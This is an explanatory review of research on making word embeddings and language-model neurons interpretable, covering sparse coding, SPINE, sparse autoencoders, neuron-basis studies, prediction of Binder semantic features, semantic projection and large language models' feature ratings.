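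The researchers built vectors for 35,560 words from a large collection of web pages and compared NNSE with SVD at three lengths:

| Dimensions | Dimensions active per word (NNSE) | Intruders found, NNSE | Intruders found, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 29 | 92% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 86% | 28% |

The top words of one randomly chosen NNSE dimension were "bristol", "thames", "southampton", "brighton" and "poole". Those of an SVD dimension were "well", "long", "if", "year" and "watch".

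Making the dimensions readable required longer vectors. SVD did best on tests of similarity and categorisation with 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE needed at least 1,000 to reach about the same level. An SVD dimension can help describe every word in the vocabulary, but an NNSE dimension in the longest version is active for only about 1,800 words, so covering the vocabulary takes more dimensions. The two methods were also almost equally good at predicting brain activity for the 60 nouns in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. This similarity makes sense because Murphy and colleagues computed NNSE from a table that SVD had already compressed to 2,000 columns. They describe NNSE as another way of encoding the information in the SVD model.

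### Making existing embeddings sparse

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied the same idea to finished embeddings, which avoids going back to the corpus. For each embedding x they looked for a sparse vector a by minimising

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

The last term keeps the patterns in D small, which NNSE does by limiting their length. "Overcomplete" means that the new vectors have more dimensions than the old ones. GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions became vectors with 3,000 dimensions, in which 91% of the values were zero. In a second version, the researchers banned negative values and then replaced every nonzero value with 1, so that a word either has a feature or lacks it, as in the older componential theories.

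The sparse vectors did better than the originals on most tasks. Over seven tests and four sets of embeddings, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2, and a version with only zeros and ones did slightly better than that. However, the skip-gram vectors' score on SimLex-999, a test of similarity judgement, fell from 43.6 to 41.7. Six of the seven tests involved training a classifier on the vectors, and a classifier has ten times as many weights to adjust when the vectors are ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra weights rather than from readability. In a five-word intrusion test, judges found 57% of the intruders for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones.

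Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the matrix calculation with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer:

z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̃ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is a 300-dimensional embedding, x̃ is the network's reconstruction of it, and z, with 1,000 dimensions, is the new word vector. The function f turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

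| Term | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | average of ‖x − x̃‖² | Losing information from the embedding |
| Average sparsity loss | Σ max(0, ρ − 0.15)², summed over dimensions | Dimensions whose average value over all words, ρ, is above 0.15 |
| Partial sparsity loss | average over words of Σ z(1 − z) | Values between 0 and 1 |

The second term alone would allow a dimension to reach an average of 0.15 by having the value 0.15 for every word, with no zeros. The third term adds a penalty of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word in that case, but no penalty when 15% of the words have the value 1 and the rest have 0.

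Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original embeddings and with Faruqui's method, using five words per question:

| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui's method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

People were barely better than chance on the original dimensions. SPINE's effect on other tasks depended on the starting vectors. It improved six of seven scores when it started from GloVe vectors, but only three when it started from word2vec. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell in both cases, from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec.

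Using 2,000 or more dimensions made SPINE more coherent but much worse at other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the extreme case would be one dimension per word. Anyone could read such vectors, but any two different words would have a cosine similarity of 0, so the vectors wouldn't show that "pear" is more like "plum" than like "government".

Intrusion scores are hard to compare between studies. Faruqui's method scored 71% in Faruqui's paper but 28% and 42% in Subramanian's. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the most variance in each set of vectors, while Subramanian's team drew 300 of 1,000 at random. The two teams also used different embeddings and lengths.

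### Automatic scores

Testing every dimension on people is slow, so Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proposed a score that a program can calculate. They collected 6,559 words in 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and geography. For dimension i and category j, with n words in the category, the score is

IS(i, j) = 100 × (category words among the top λn words of the dimension) / n

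They also calculated the score for the bottom of the ranking and kept the higher of the two. A dimension's score is its highest category score, and an embedding's score is the average over its dimensions. They recommended setting λ to 5, which means that for a category of 20 words, the program would look at the top 100 words of the dimension. Finding 6 of the 20 there would give a score of 30.

GloVe scored 12.0 on this measure, and a set of random numbers scored 5.1. Some single dimensions matched categories. One was mainly about sciences, and another combined housing, rooms and sciences. But these results don't show that GloVe's own axes are easier to interpret than other directions in the same space. Words from one category lie close together in GloVe, so they tend to have similar values along any direction, while in a random space they are scattered. A randomly rotated copy of GloVe would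 have been a more informative comparison.

Şenel and colleagues also used the categories to build a new set of vectors with one dimension per category, which scored 71.3. The score is high partly because they used the same categories to define the dimensions and to grade them. It also depends on which categories the list includes. One of NNSE's dimensions has "nosy", "averse", "leery", "unsympathetic" and "snotty" as its top words. A person can recognise these as unfriendly attitudes, but the dimension can score well only if the list has a category for them.

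### Choosing better axes

Another approach keeps the number of dimensions and rotates the vectors to make the dimensions easier to interpret. Rotation preserves the cosines between words, so it doesn't change scores on similarity tests that use them. But Şenel and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Zobnin that limits what rotation can do. Zobnin measured interpretability by how strongly similar words cluster along each dimension. The total over all dimensions stays the same under any rotation, so rotating can only make some dimensions more interpretable by making others less so. That may still be useful to someone who needs only a few readable dimensions.

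Independent component analysis (ICA) provides a criterion for choosing the axes. It assumes that each coordinate is a mixture of underlying quantities that vary independently. Mixtures of many independent quantities tend to follow a normal distribution, so ICA rescales the space to have equal variance in every direction and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from normal as possible. GloVe's coordinates look like such mixtures, since 255 of the 300 that Şenel and colleagues tested were statistically indistinguishable from a normal distribution. A readable dimension would usually be far from normal, with values near zero for most words and large values for a few.

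ICA does not need extra dimensions or a penalty, but its initial rescaling can change the cosines between words. It also guarantees only that the coordinates are as independent as the method can make them, so finding out whether people recognise anything in each coordinate's top words still requires something like an intrusion test.

### Larger vocabularies and repeated training

SPINE's 75% score came from a vocabulary of common words. It scored much lower in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, where Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) trained it on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. In each question, nineteen master's students in language technology saw three top words from a dimension and an intruder. They identified the intruder with confidence in only 36% of the SPINE questions, and in another 20% they hesitated between the intruder and one other word.

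The researchers also tested their own method, SINr, which builds a network linking words that occur together and divides it into communities. Each dimension measures how strongly a word is connected to one community. The two versions of SINr scored 31% and 35% and used far less computation than SPINE.

Vocabulary size may not be the only reason for the drop, since NNSE scored 92% with more than twice as many words as SPINE's original test. Prouteau and colleagues let people say they were unsure, while earlier studies made them choose. They also showed people three top words, which give fewer clues than four or five, and used settings that Subramanian's team had tuned on English. They did not test the original word2vec vectors, so it is unclear how much SPINE improved on them.

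The dimensions are also unstable. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, trained SPINE twice and found that the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. Many different sets of axes apparently satisfy SPINE's objective about equally well, even though it prefers some axes to others. Anyone who had named 1,000 dimensions would have to start again after retraining. Xia and Zhu's alternative describes each word as a sparse combination of other words, so every dimension corresponds to a particular word in the vocabulary. This gives the dimensions fixed labels, but it explains words only in terms of other words.

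### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Each layer of a language model contains artificial neurons, units that each compute a single number from the layer's input. In 2023 most researchers thought these neurons were a poor place to look for meaning. Anthropic (2023) called many of them polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example came from an image-recognition network, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features to represent than neurons will store several unrelated features in each neuron.

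Anthropic's remedy was a sparse autoencoder, which, much like SPINE, expands a vector into a longer one with few active values and learns to reconstruct the original from it. SPINE takes as input one static embedding per word, while a sparse autoencoder for a language model takes the model's internal activity at each position in a text, so the same word can activate different features in different sentences.

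Researchers again choose the number of features. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* compares this number to a knob that controls resolution, with more features giving a finer view. Artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which is evidence that the model uses the feature. None of the intrusion tests on word vectors could provide this kind of evidence.

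However, readable features do not always come from what a network has learned. A sparse autoencoder can pick up some of the text's own structure even from a network with random weights.

### Why neurons can have preferred axes

The rotation argument does not apply to a model's neurons in the way it applies to skip-gram vectors. Skip-gram also has a nonlinear function, σ, but it acts on the single number c · w, which rotation leaves unchanged. A block of neurons applies its function to each coordinate separately:

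h = f(Wx)

where x is the input, W is a matrix of learned weights, and h holds the neurons' values. One common choice of f keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose Wx is (1, −1), and consider a rotation of 45 degrees anticlockwise:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply f, then rotate | (1, 0) → (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotate, then apply f | (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0) |

The results differ, so rotating the neurons changes what the network computes, and in general no rotation of the later weights can undo the change. Reordering the neurons without mixing them is harmless.

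This encourages features to line up with neurons during training. If one neuron carried two unrelated features, a strongly negative contribution from the first could push the sum below zero and erase the second. This pressure may be too weak to limit every neuron to one feature, and it depends on the choice of f. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a different f raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, though it may have made other features harder to find.

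The argument applies to neurons and to SPINE's middle layer, whose values go through a function of this kind. A language model's input token embeddings and the vectors passed between its layers do not go through such a function, so their coordinates have no similar reason to be readable.

### Findings from 2026

Several studies in 2026 re-examined single neurons and found them more readable than researchers had thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

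In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

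Cammarata helped discover the early examples of polysemantic neurons and now thinks that researchers, himself included, misread them. In his view, many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts responding to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on how many weak responses one includes and what one treats as a single thing.

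*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, offers firmer tests. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of what a neuron does and checked whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with values simulated from its description, this undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

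Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods could, which suggests that the models use many of these readable features.

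Critics doubt how far the findings go. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's post amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, since someone could know every neuron's main function without knowing how thousands of neurons work together to produce an answer.

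The number of neurons needed for each token also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 models needed to stay within the same increase in error. Among the Gemma 3 models, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest.

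### What a coherent dimension leaves unexplained

All of these methods produce a dimension first and leave a reader to name it from a small sample of words. An intrusion test on the 1,000-dimensional NNSE vectors uses a dimension's five top words, but the average dimension is active for about 1,800, so people may agree on a label that fits few words beyond the top of the list. Tigges and colleagues' approach is stricter because a wrong description leads to wrong predictions. A similar test for word vectors would give people a dimension's name and ask them to predict which new words score high on it. The meaning of a Binder feature, by contrast, is set by the question raters answer, before any word has a value.

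A readable direction may also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector to be added to a language model's internal activity, and it steered the model towards a different task at each of four sizes. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a name that fits a direction at a small value can be wrong at a large one.

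Even a correct name for a dimension may not describe a property of the thing. The largest SVD dimension for "pear" had nothing to do with fruit. In NNSE, the word's largest weight, 0.84, is on a dimension whose top words are "raspberry", "peach" and "pear", and its next largest, 0.25, is on one whose top words are "peaches", "apricots" and "pears". Both dimensions are clearly about fruit, and they differ mostly in whether the words are singular or plural. Neither dimension represents the fact that a pear is sweet, green or soft.

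The dimensions for "motorbike" are closer to topics:

| Weight | Some of the top words |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, harley, motorcycle, cycling |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak |
| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, convertible, minivan |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, litigation, accident |
| 0.08 | speedway, indy, nascar, race |

Murphy and colleagues contrast this list with the output of Strudel, a 2010 program that extracts descriptive properties from text. Its properties for "motorbike" include "ride", "rider", "sidecar", "road" and "helmet", which are more like what people write in a production norm study. The fourth NNSE dimension, whose highest-scoring word is "attorney", reflects the kind of text in which "motorbike" occurs, though a reader might infer from it that motorbikes are dangerous.

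## Which human-rated features can be predicted from word embeddings?

A trained mapping can predict most of the 65 Binder features fairly well from a word's embedding, even for words it was not trained on. It predicts features of thought, cause and social life best, and some features of sight and sound almost as well. Features of space and time are among the hardest to predict.

### Feature mapping

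A feature mapping takes a word's embedding and outputs a predicted rating for each feature. The simplest kind is linear. For a 300-dimensional embedding, its prediction for Colour is

predicted Colour = b + m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + … + m₃₀₀e₃₀₀

where e₁ to e₃₀₀ are the embedding's coordinates, and the program learns b and the weights m₁ to m₃₀₀ from words that people have rated. Each feature has its own weights, so a mapping to all 65 features has 19,500 of them. A small neural network can do the same job and can also capture relationships that a weighted sum misses.

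The test has to use words that the mapping did not learn from. Because the Binder set has only 535 words, researchers usually leave out one word at a time:

1. Set one word aside, say "piano".
2. Train the mapping on the embeddings and ratings of all the other words.
3. Give the mapping the embedding of "piano" and record the 65 ratings it predicts.
4. Repeat the process for every other word.

Researchers then compare the predicted ratings with the human ratings in two ways. Feature-wise correlation takes one feature, such as Loud, and measures how well the predicted and human ratings agree across all the words. Word-wise correlation takes one word, such as "piano", and measures the agreement across its 65 features. A mapping that predicts the same average profile for every word can still get a positive word-wise score, because some features have higher ratings than others for most words.

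### Partial least squares

Ordinary regression works badly when vectors have more dimensions than there are rated words. ELMo, a contextual model from 2018, produces vectors with 1,024 dimensions. When there are about 530 training words, many sets of weights fit them perfectly, and nothing in the data shows which would work for a new word.

Partial least squares regression avoids this by using only a few directions in the embedding space, called components. It picks directions along which the words' positions vary together with their ratings. Here is an invented example with one feature, in which every number is a difference from the average:

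| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| grass | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| idea | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The method finds the first component by multiplying each dimension's values by the Colour values and adding up the results. This gives 9 for dimension 1 and 1 for dimension 2, so the component points in the direction (9, 1), mostly along dimension 1. A regression on the words' positions along this direction predicts Colour values of 1.7 for "lemon", 1.3 for "grass" and −3.0 for "idea". The method then looks for another direction to account for the remaining errors.

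A second component would make the fit exact, but with three words and two dimensions, two components would fit any Colour ratings exactly, even random ones. The exact fit would therefore be no evidence that the mapping works for a fourth word. Adding components makes the mapping follow its training data more closely, which captures more useful information at first but eventually fits chance patterns in the sample.

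Each component is a direction that varies with a weighted combination of the 65 features, so related features such as Taste and Smell can share a component. Chersoni and colleagues tried 10 to 100 components, training on 80% of the words and testing on the rest. Using 30 to 50 components worked best for every embedding, and they chose 30.

### Accuracy

Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, predicted the Binder features from six sets of 300-dimensional vectors. They came from three methods, each trained on Wikipedia and on the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA). For each set, Utsumi trained a linear mapping and a small network with 150 hidden units. The average feature-wise correlations were:

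| Vectors | Wikipedia, linear | Wikipedia, network | COCA, linear | COCA, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.598 | 0.634 |
| GloVe | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| PPMI with SVD | 0.429 | 0.483 | 0.454 | 0.440 |

COCA gave better results in five of the six comparisons, although it has less than a third as many words as the Wikipedia corpus. Utsumi used a version of COCA that reduces inflected words to their base forms, which may have helped. The network usually did better than the linear mapping, but only slightly, so a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions captures most of the predictable information.

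Three years later, Chersoni and colleagues got higher scores with partial least squares. They compared ten types of embedding, training the eight static ones on 3.9 billion tokens of web text and Wikipedia. To test how well the predictions identified words, they ranked all 534 rated vectors (leaving out one of the two for "used") by cosine similarity to each predicted vector and checked how high the right word came. The table shows seven of the ten types and the random baseline.

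| Vectors | Feature-wise correlation | Word-wise correlation | Right word first | Right word in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.82 | 30% | 76% |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 0.77 | 0.82 | 23% | 74% |
| ELMo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 22% | 68% |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.81 | 20% | 70% |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 0.74 | 0.80 | 19% | 64% |
| PPMI with SVD, two-word window | 0.70 | 0.77 | 14% | 57% |
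| GloVe | 0.69 | 0.76 | 18% | 58% |
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0% | 1% |

A mapping from random vectors reaches a word-wise correlation of 0.20 just by learning which features tend to have high ratings. Its feature-wise correlation is close to zero, so the feature-wise measure is stricter.

The skip-gram vectors with grammatical contexts, which resemble the dependency-based vectors in Abnar and colleagues' brain study, matched BERT on both correlations, but BERT more often ranked the right word first. The same features were easy or hard to predict from the two contextual models as from the static embeddings. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that contextual models' main advantage is distinguishing a word's different uses, an advantage that disappears when researchers average 1,000 occurrences of the word into a single vector.

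Chersoni and colleagues attribute their higher scores to their choice of text, but they also used a different mapping method and a context window of two words on each side, whereas Utsumi used ten. Narrow windows tend to give similar vectors to words of the same kind rather than words on the same topic, which should help predict features that most members of a category share.

### Easy and hard features

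Both studies found that features of thought, cause and social life were among the easiest to predict. Utsumi's best mapping had average correlations above 0.7 for the causal, cognitive, social and attentional domains. Chersoni and colleagues also predicted Human and Communication especially well.

Sensory and motor features were harder to predict on average, but they varied widely. Utsumi found that Vision, Pattern, Shape, Texture and Sound were as predictable as the abstract features. In Chersoni and colleagues' study, Colour, Shape, Motion and Biomotion were among the best-predicted visual features, and Loud, Music and Speech were predicted well compared with other auditory features. Fast was much easier to predict than Slow. Taste was one of the best-predicted domains in their results but was at the opposite end of Utsumi's chart from the best domains. Taste has only one feature, so its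 average is less stable than that of Vision, which has 15.

Spatial and temporal features were hard to predict in both studies, although Chersoni and colleagues found exceptions in Landmark, Scene and Path. They suggest that people need several senses to learn about space, and that people understand time mainly in spatial terms. Grammatical contexts improved predictions for Time and spatial features, so some of the information that a two-word window misses is still in the text.

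If raters disagreed about a feature, no mapping could predict its average rating well, so a low score does not always mean that the embedding lacks the information. Binder and colleagues measured agreement across each word's full set of feature ratings, so their figures don't show how much noisy ratings contribute to the difficulty of predicting a feature such as Near.

A high score can also be misleading. Utsumi points out that many Binder features measure only how important an attribute is to a word, so correctly predicting a high Colour rating for "lemon" does not mean predicting that lemons are yellow. This matters little for features such as Bright and Happy, because the importance and the value are nearly the same.

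Both studies also predicted features better for words that name people, animals and objects than for words that name properties. Utsumi's results were good for musical instruments, food and vehicles, concrete things that people might be expected to know mainly through perception.

Utsumi also grouped the words by their predicted features and compared the groups with the 28 that Binder and colleagues found from the real ratings. He measured the match by entropy, which is 0 when all the words in each of Binder's groups fall in the same new group and rises as they spread across several. Average entropy was 0.434 for the predicted features and 0.459 for the original embeddings. Converting the embeddings into features therefore made them slightly more like the human ratings, although it added no new information about the individual words.

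### Emotion

The two studies differ on emotional features. Utsumi found them harder to predict than social and cognitive ones, which was surprising because programs often detect positive and negative opinions in text successfully. Utsumi concluded that people probably learn about emotions more from having them than from language. Chersoni and colleagues reported good correlations for emotional features, with negative emotions easier to predict than positive ones, and concluded that patterns of word use help shape a word's emotional content.

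The studies disagree partly because they use different standards of comparison. Utsumi compared emotion with the most predictable domains, whereas Chersoni and colleagues described how high the correlations were, and their correlations were higher overall. The web pages in their corpus may also contain more personal feeling than Wikipedia does. Partial least squares might also help, because Binder's ten emotional features overlap and can share components. The narrower window probably isn't the reason, since it tends to bring opposites such as "good" and "bad" closer together. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

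Later results suggest that text contains a lot of emotional information. When Utsumi extended the analysis in 2020, the mappings successfully predicted emotional features for abstract words. This makes sense because most of the Binder words are concrete, and many, such as "lake" and "subway", probably have too little emotional content to rank reliably. *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics* (Utsumi, 2022) describes emotional information as "highly likely to be encoded in textual vectors".

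### Explaining what a classifier learns

Chersoni and colleagues also used predicted Binder features to study what a classifier learns when it sorts words, for instance into animate and inanimate nouns. They trained one classifier on the original embeddings and another on the Binder features predicted for the same words, then looked at which features had the largest weights in the second classifier.

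| The classifier identifies | Features with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| Animate nouns | Face, Body, Human, Speech, Biomotion |
| Concrete nouns | Shape, Vision, Weight, Texture, Touch |
| Positive words | Pleasant, Happy, Benefit, Needs, Self |
| Verbs of cooking | Taste, Temperature, Smell, Head, Practice |
| Verbs of running | Lower Limb, Motion, Path, Fast, Biomotion |

These lists match what people would expect. The match is less clear for verbs like "break", which work in both "the man broke the vase" and "the vase broke". Their top features were Slow, Complexity, Temperature, Upper Limb and Short. Chersoni and colleagues note that Temperature may be on the list because "warm", "heat" and "cool" are verbs of this type.

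The predicted features can also explain classifiers' mistakes. A classifier using fastText failed to label "keen" (to wail) as a verb for a sound. The strongest predicted features for "keen" included Cognition, Social and Pleasant, which fit the much more common adjective. Another classifier wrongly labelled "judge" as a verb for a manner of speaking, and the word's top predicted feature was Speech.

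To test the explanations more generally, the researchers measured how far a word's strongest features match those of the task. Suppose the top three features for the task are Pleasant, Happy and Benefit, and a word's top three, in order, are Pleasant, Loud and Happy. The share of matching features is 1/1 after the first feature, 1/2 after two and 2/3 after three. The average of these, 0.72, is the word's score. (The published analysis used the top 20 features.)

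If features explain the classifier's success, tasks should be easier when words in the target class score much higher on those features than words outside it. This gap correlated with accuracy across the tasks at 0.65 to 0.78 for the skip-gram, GloVe and fastText embeddings. The correlation was only 0.23 to 0.43 for the PPMI vectors, which also performed poorly on the tasks.

GloVe's 96% accuracy on animacy is less impressive than it looks, because calling every noun animate would have scored 83%. The weights also come from the second classifier, so they show that Face and Body are enough to identify animate nouns, but the first classifier may have relied on something else that correlates with them.

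### Semantic projection

A feature mapping needs hundreds of rated words for training. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, avoided this by using the vectors of opposite words. The difference between the vectors for "large" and "small" gives a direction in the embedding space, and a word's position along it is an estimate of size:

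size(w) = w · (large − small) / |large − small|

Suppose "small" is at (1, 2) and "large" is at (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table uses invented vectors for three animals.

| Animal | Vector | Calculation | Position on the size line |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 0.5) | (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 | 1.0 |
| horse | (4, 1) | (3 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 5 | 3.2 |
| tiger | (0.5, 4) | (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 4) / 5 | 3.5 |

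In the full space, the horse is closer to the mouse (a distance of 3.0) than to the tiger (4.6). On the size line, it is much closer to the tiger. The same vectors could put the animals in a different order on a line from "safe" to "dangerous". Comparing words along such lines answers the complaint that embeddings show how similar two words are but not in what respect.

Grand and colleagues used three words at each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine lines connecting opposite words. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or sports by danger. For each combination, they compared the items' positions along the averaged line in GloVe with ratings from 25 people.

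The median correlation was 0.47, and 25 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender. The lowest were −0.15, for cities by cost, and −0.12, for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors. Raters mostly agreed with each other even where projection failed, so disagreement between them does not explain most of the failures.

These scores are lower than those for the Binder features, but the task is harder because projection is not trained on ratings and has to rank items within a category, such as animals. A mapping tested on the whole Binder list can score well on Loud partly by separating instruments from fruit. Projection also estimates an attribute's value, which many Binder ratings do not record.

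Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues used only one end, such as the words for "large", the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "large" probably shares a lot with the vector for "small", such as being an adjective that describes objects, and subtracting one from the other removes most of this.

The result also depends on the words chosen to define the line. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that a line such as "small" to "large" had an average cosine of only 0.53 with the average of the other eight lines for its feature. Its cosine with lines for other features averaged 0.10. An embedding therefore has several loosely aligned directions for size, and no single one is the correct scale. Some Binder features, such as Face and Music, would be difficult to test this way because they have no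 obvious opposites.

### Adding pictures for abstract words

If text lacks some perceptual information, pictures might supply it. This is straightforward for "dog" but not for "evening" or "justice", which do not name visible objects. If abstract words are grounded indirectly, the relevant pictures may be of things named by the concrete words they occur with.

Utsumi tested this idea in 2022 by predicting Binder features from skip-gram vectors combined with image vectors. For each word, an image-recognition network converted 20 Flickr pictures into vectors, which Utsumi averaged. In the indirect version, Utsumi represented each abstract word by the average image vector of up to ten concrete words close to it in the text-based space, instead of using its own pictures. For "evening", these words included "dinner", "candlelight" and "sunset".

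Utsumi left out whole clusters of similar words instead of single words, which prevents the mapping from learning about a word from its closest neighbours. The table shows the average word-wise correlations, with 116 words counted as abstract.

| Input to the mapping | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Text and indirect pictures | 0.772 | 0.742 |
| Text and each word's own pictures | 0.764 | 0.744 |
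| Text only | 0.755 | 0.740 |
| Indirect pictures only | 0.626 | 0.490 |
| Each word's own pictures only | 0.536 | 0.475 |

For abstract words, indirect pictures were significantly better than the alternatives, which Utsumi takes as support for indirect grounding. But they improved on the text-only score by only 0.017. The indirect version also averaged up to 200 photographs for each abstract word, while the direct version used 20, so some of its advantage may come from less noisy vectors. Utsumi also chose the number of neighbouring words that gave the lowest prediction error on the Binder words, and the other versions had no such adjustment.

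Indirect pictures helped most with words for physical actions, sounds, periods of time and social life, but did not help with emotional words. Utsumi suggests that people may connect emotional words directly to their feelings, or that the text already contains the relevant information.

For concrete words, adding their own pictures made no significant difference to the predictions, even though earlier studies had found that images improve models of these words. Pictures did help when Utsumi reduced the part of the network that processes text to 30 units or fewer. This suggests that text and pictures contain much of the same information about the Binder features, and that a mapping with enough capacity can get most of it from text.

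### Asking large language models for ratings

Large language models allow a more direct test, since researchers can ask them the same questions as people. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this for 4,442 words with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The questions covered the 11 features of the Lancaster norms and seven from the Glasgow norms, such as pleasantness, size and how easy something is to imagine. When asked how far they experienced things through the senses, the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far human beings do.

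For each feature, the researchers compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of feature | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

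The models did worst on bodily actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about movements less often, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The pattern remained when they controlled for how concrete the words were.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives correlations with average human ratings that show how much the two OpenAI models differed:

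| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The improvement was largest for features that correlate with vision in the human ratings. In the 2025 version, the strength of that correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. Xu and colleagues conclude that images probably helped, and that the benefit spread to related features such as touch.

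The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the models could also explain this, because the companies have not published full training details. Two findings suggest caution. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4 in a further check. And in Utsumi's 2018 study, static embeddings trained without images predicted Binder's Vision feature about as well as they predicted abstract features. GPT-3.5 may therefore have scored low for vision because it was bad at answering the question, even if its training text contained the information.

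A rating task and a feature mapping measure different things, because a mapping learns from human ratings how to extract a feature. A model answering a question has to find the relevant information and convert it to a number without such training. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved language models' sensorimotor judgements. Such training makes the test more like feature mapping, and the improvement suggests that the original answers underestimated what the models could learn to predict.

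Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in 2023, so their scores do not describe current models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 frontier and open models on abstract concepts by having them list properties, as in production norm studies. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how their answers tied these concepts to experience. It also used sparse autoencoders to find features inside two Gemma 3 models that related to sensorimotor experience, internal states and social life. These models may therefore represent such information without mentioning it when they describe a concept.

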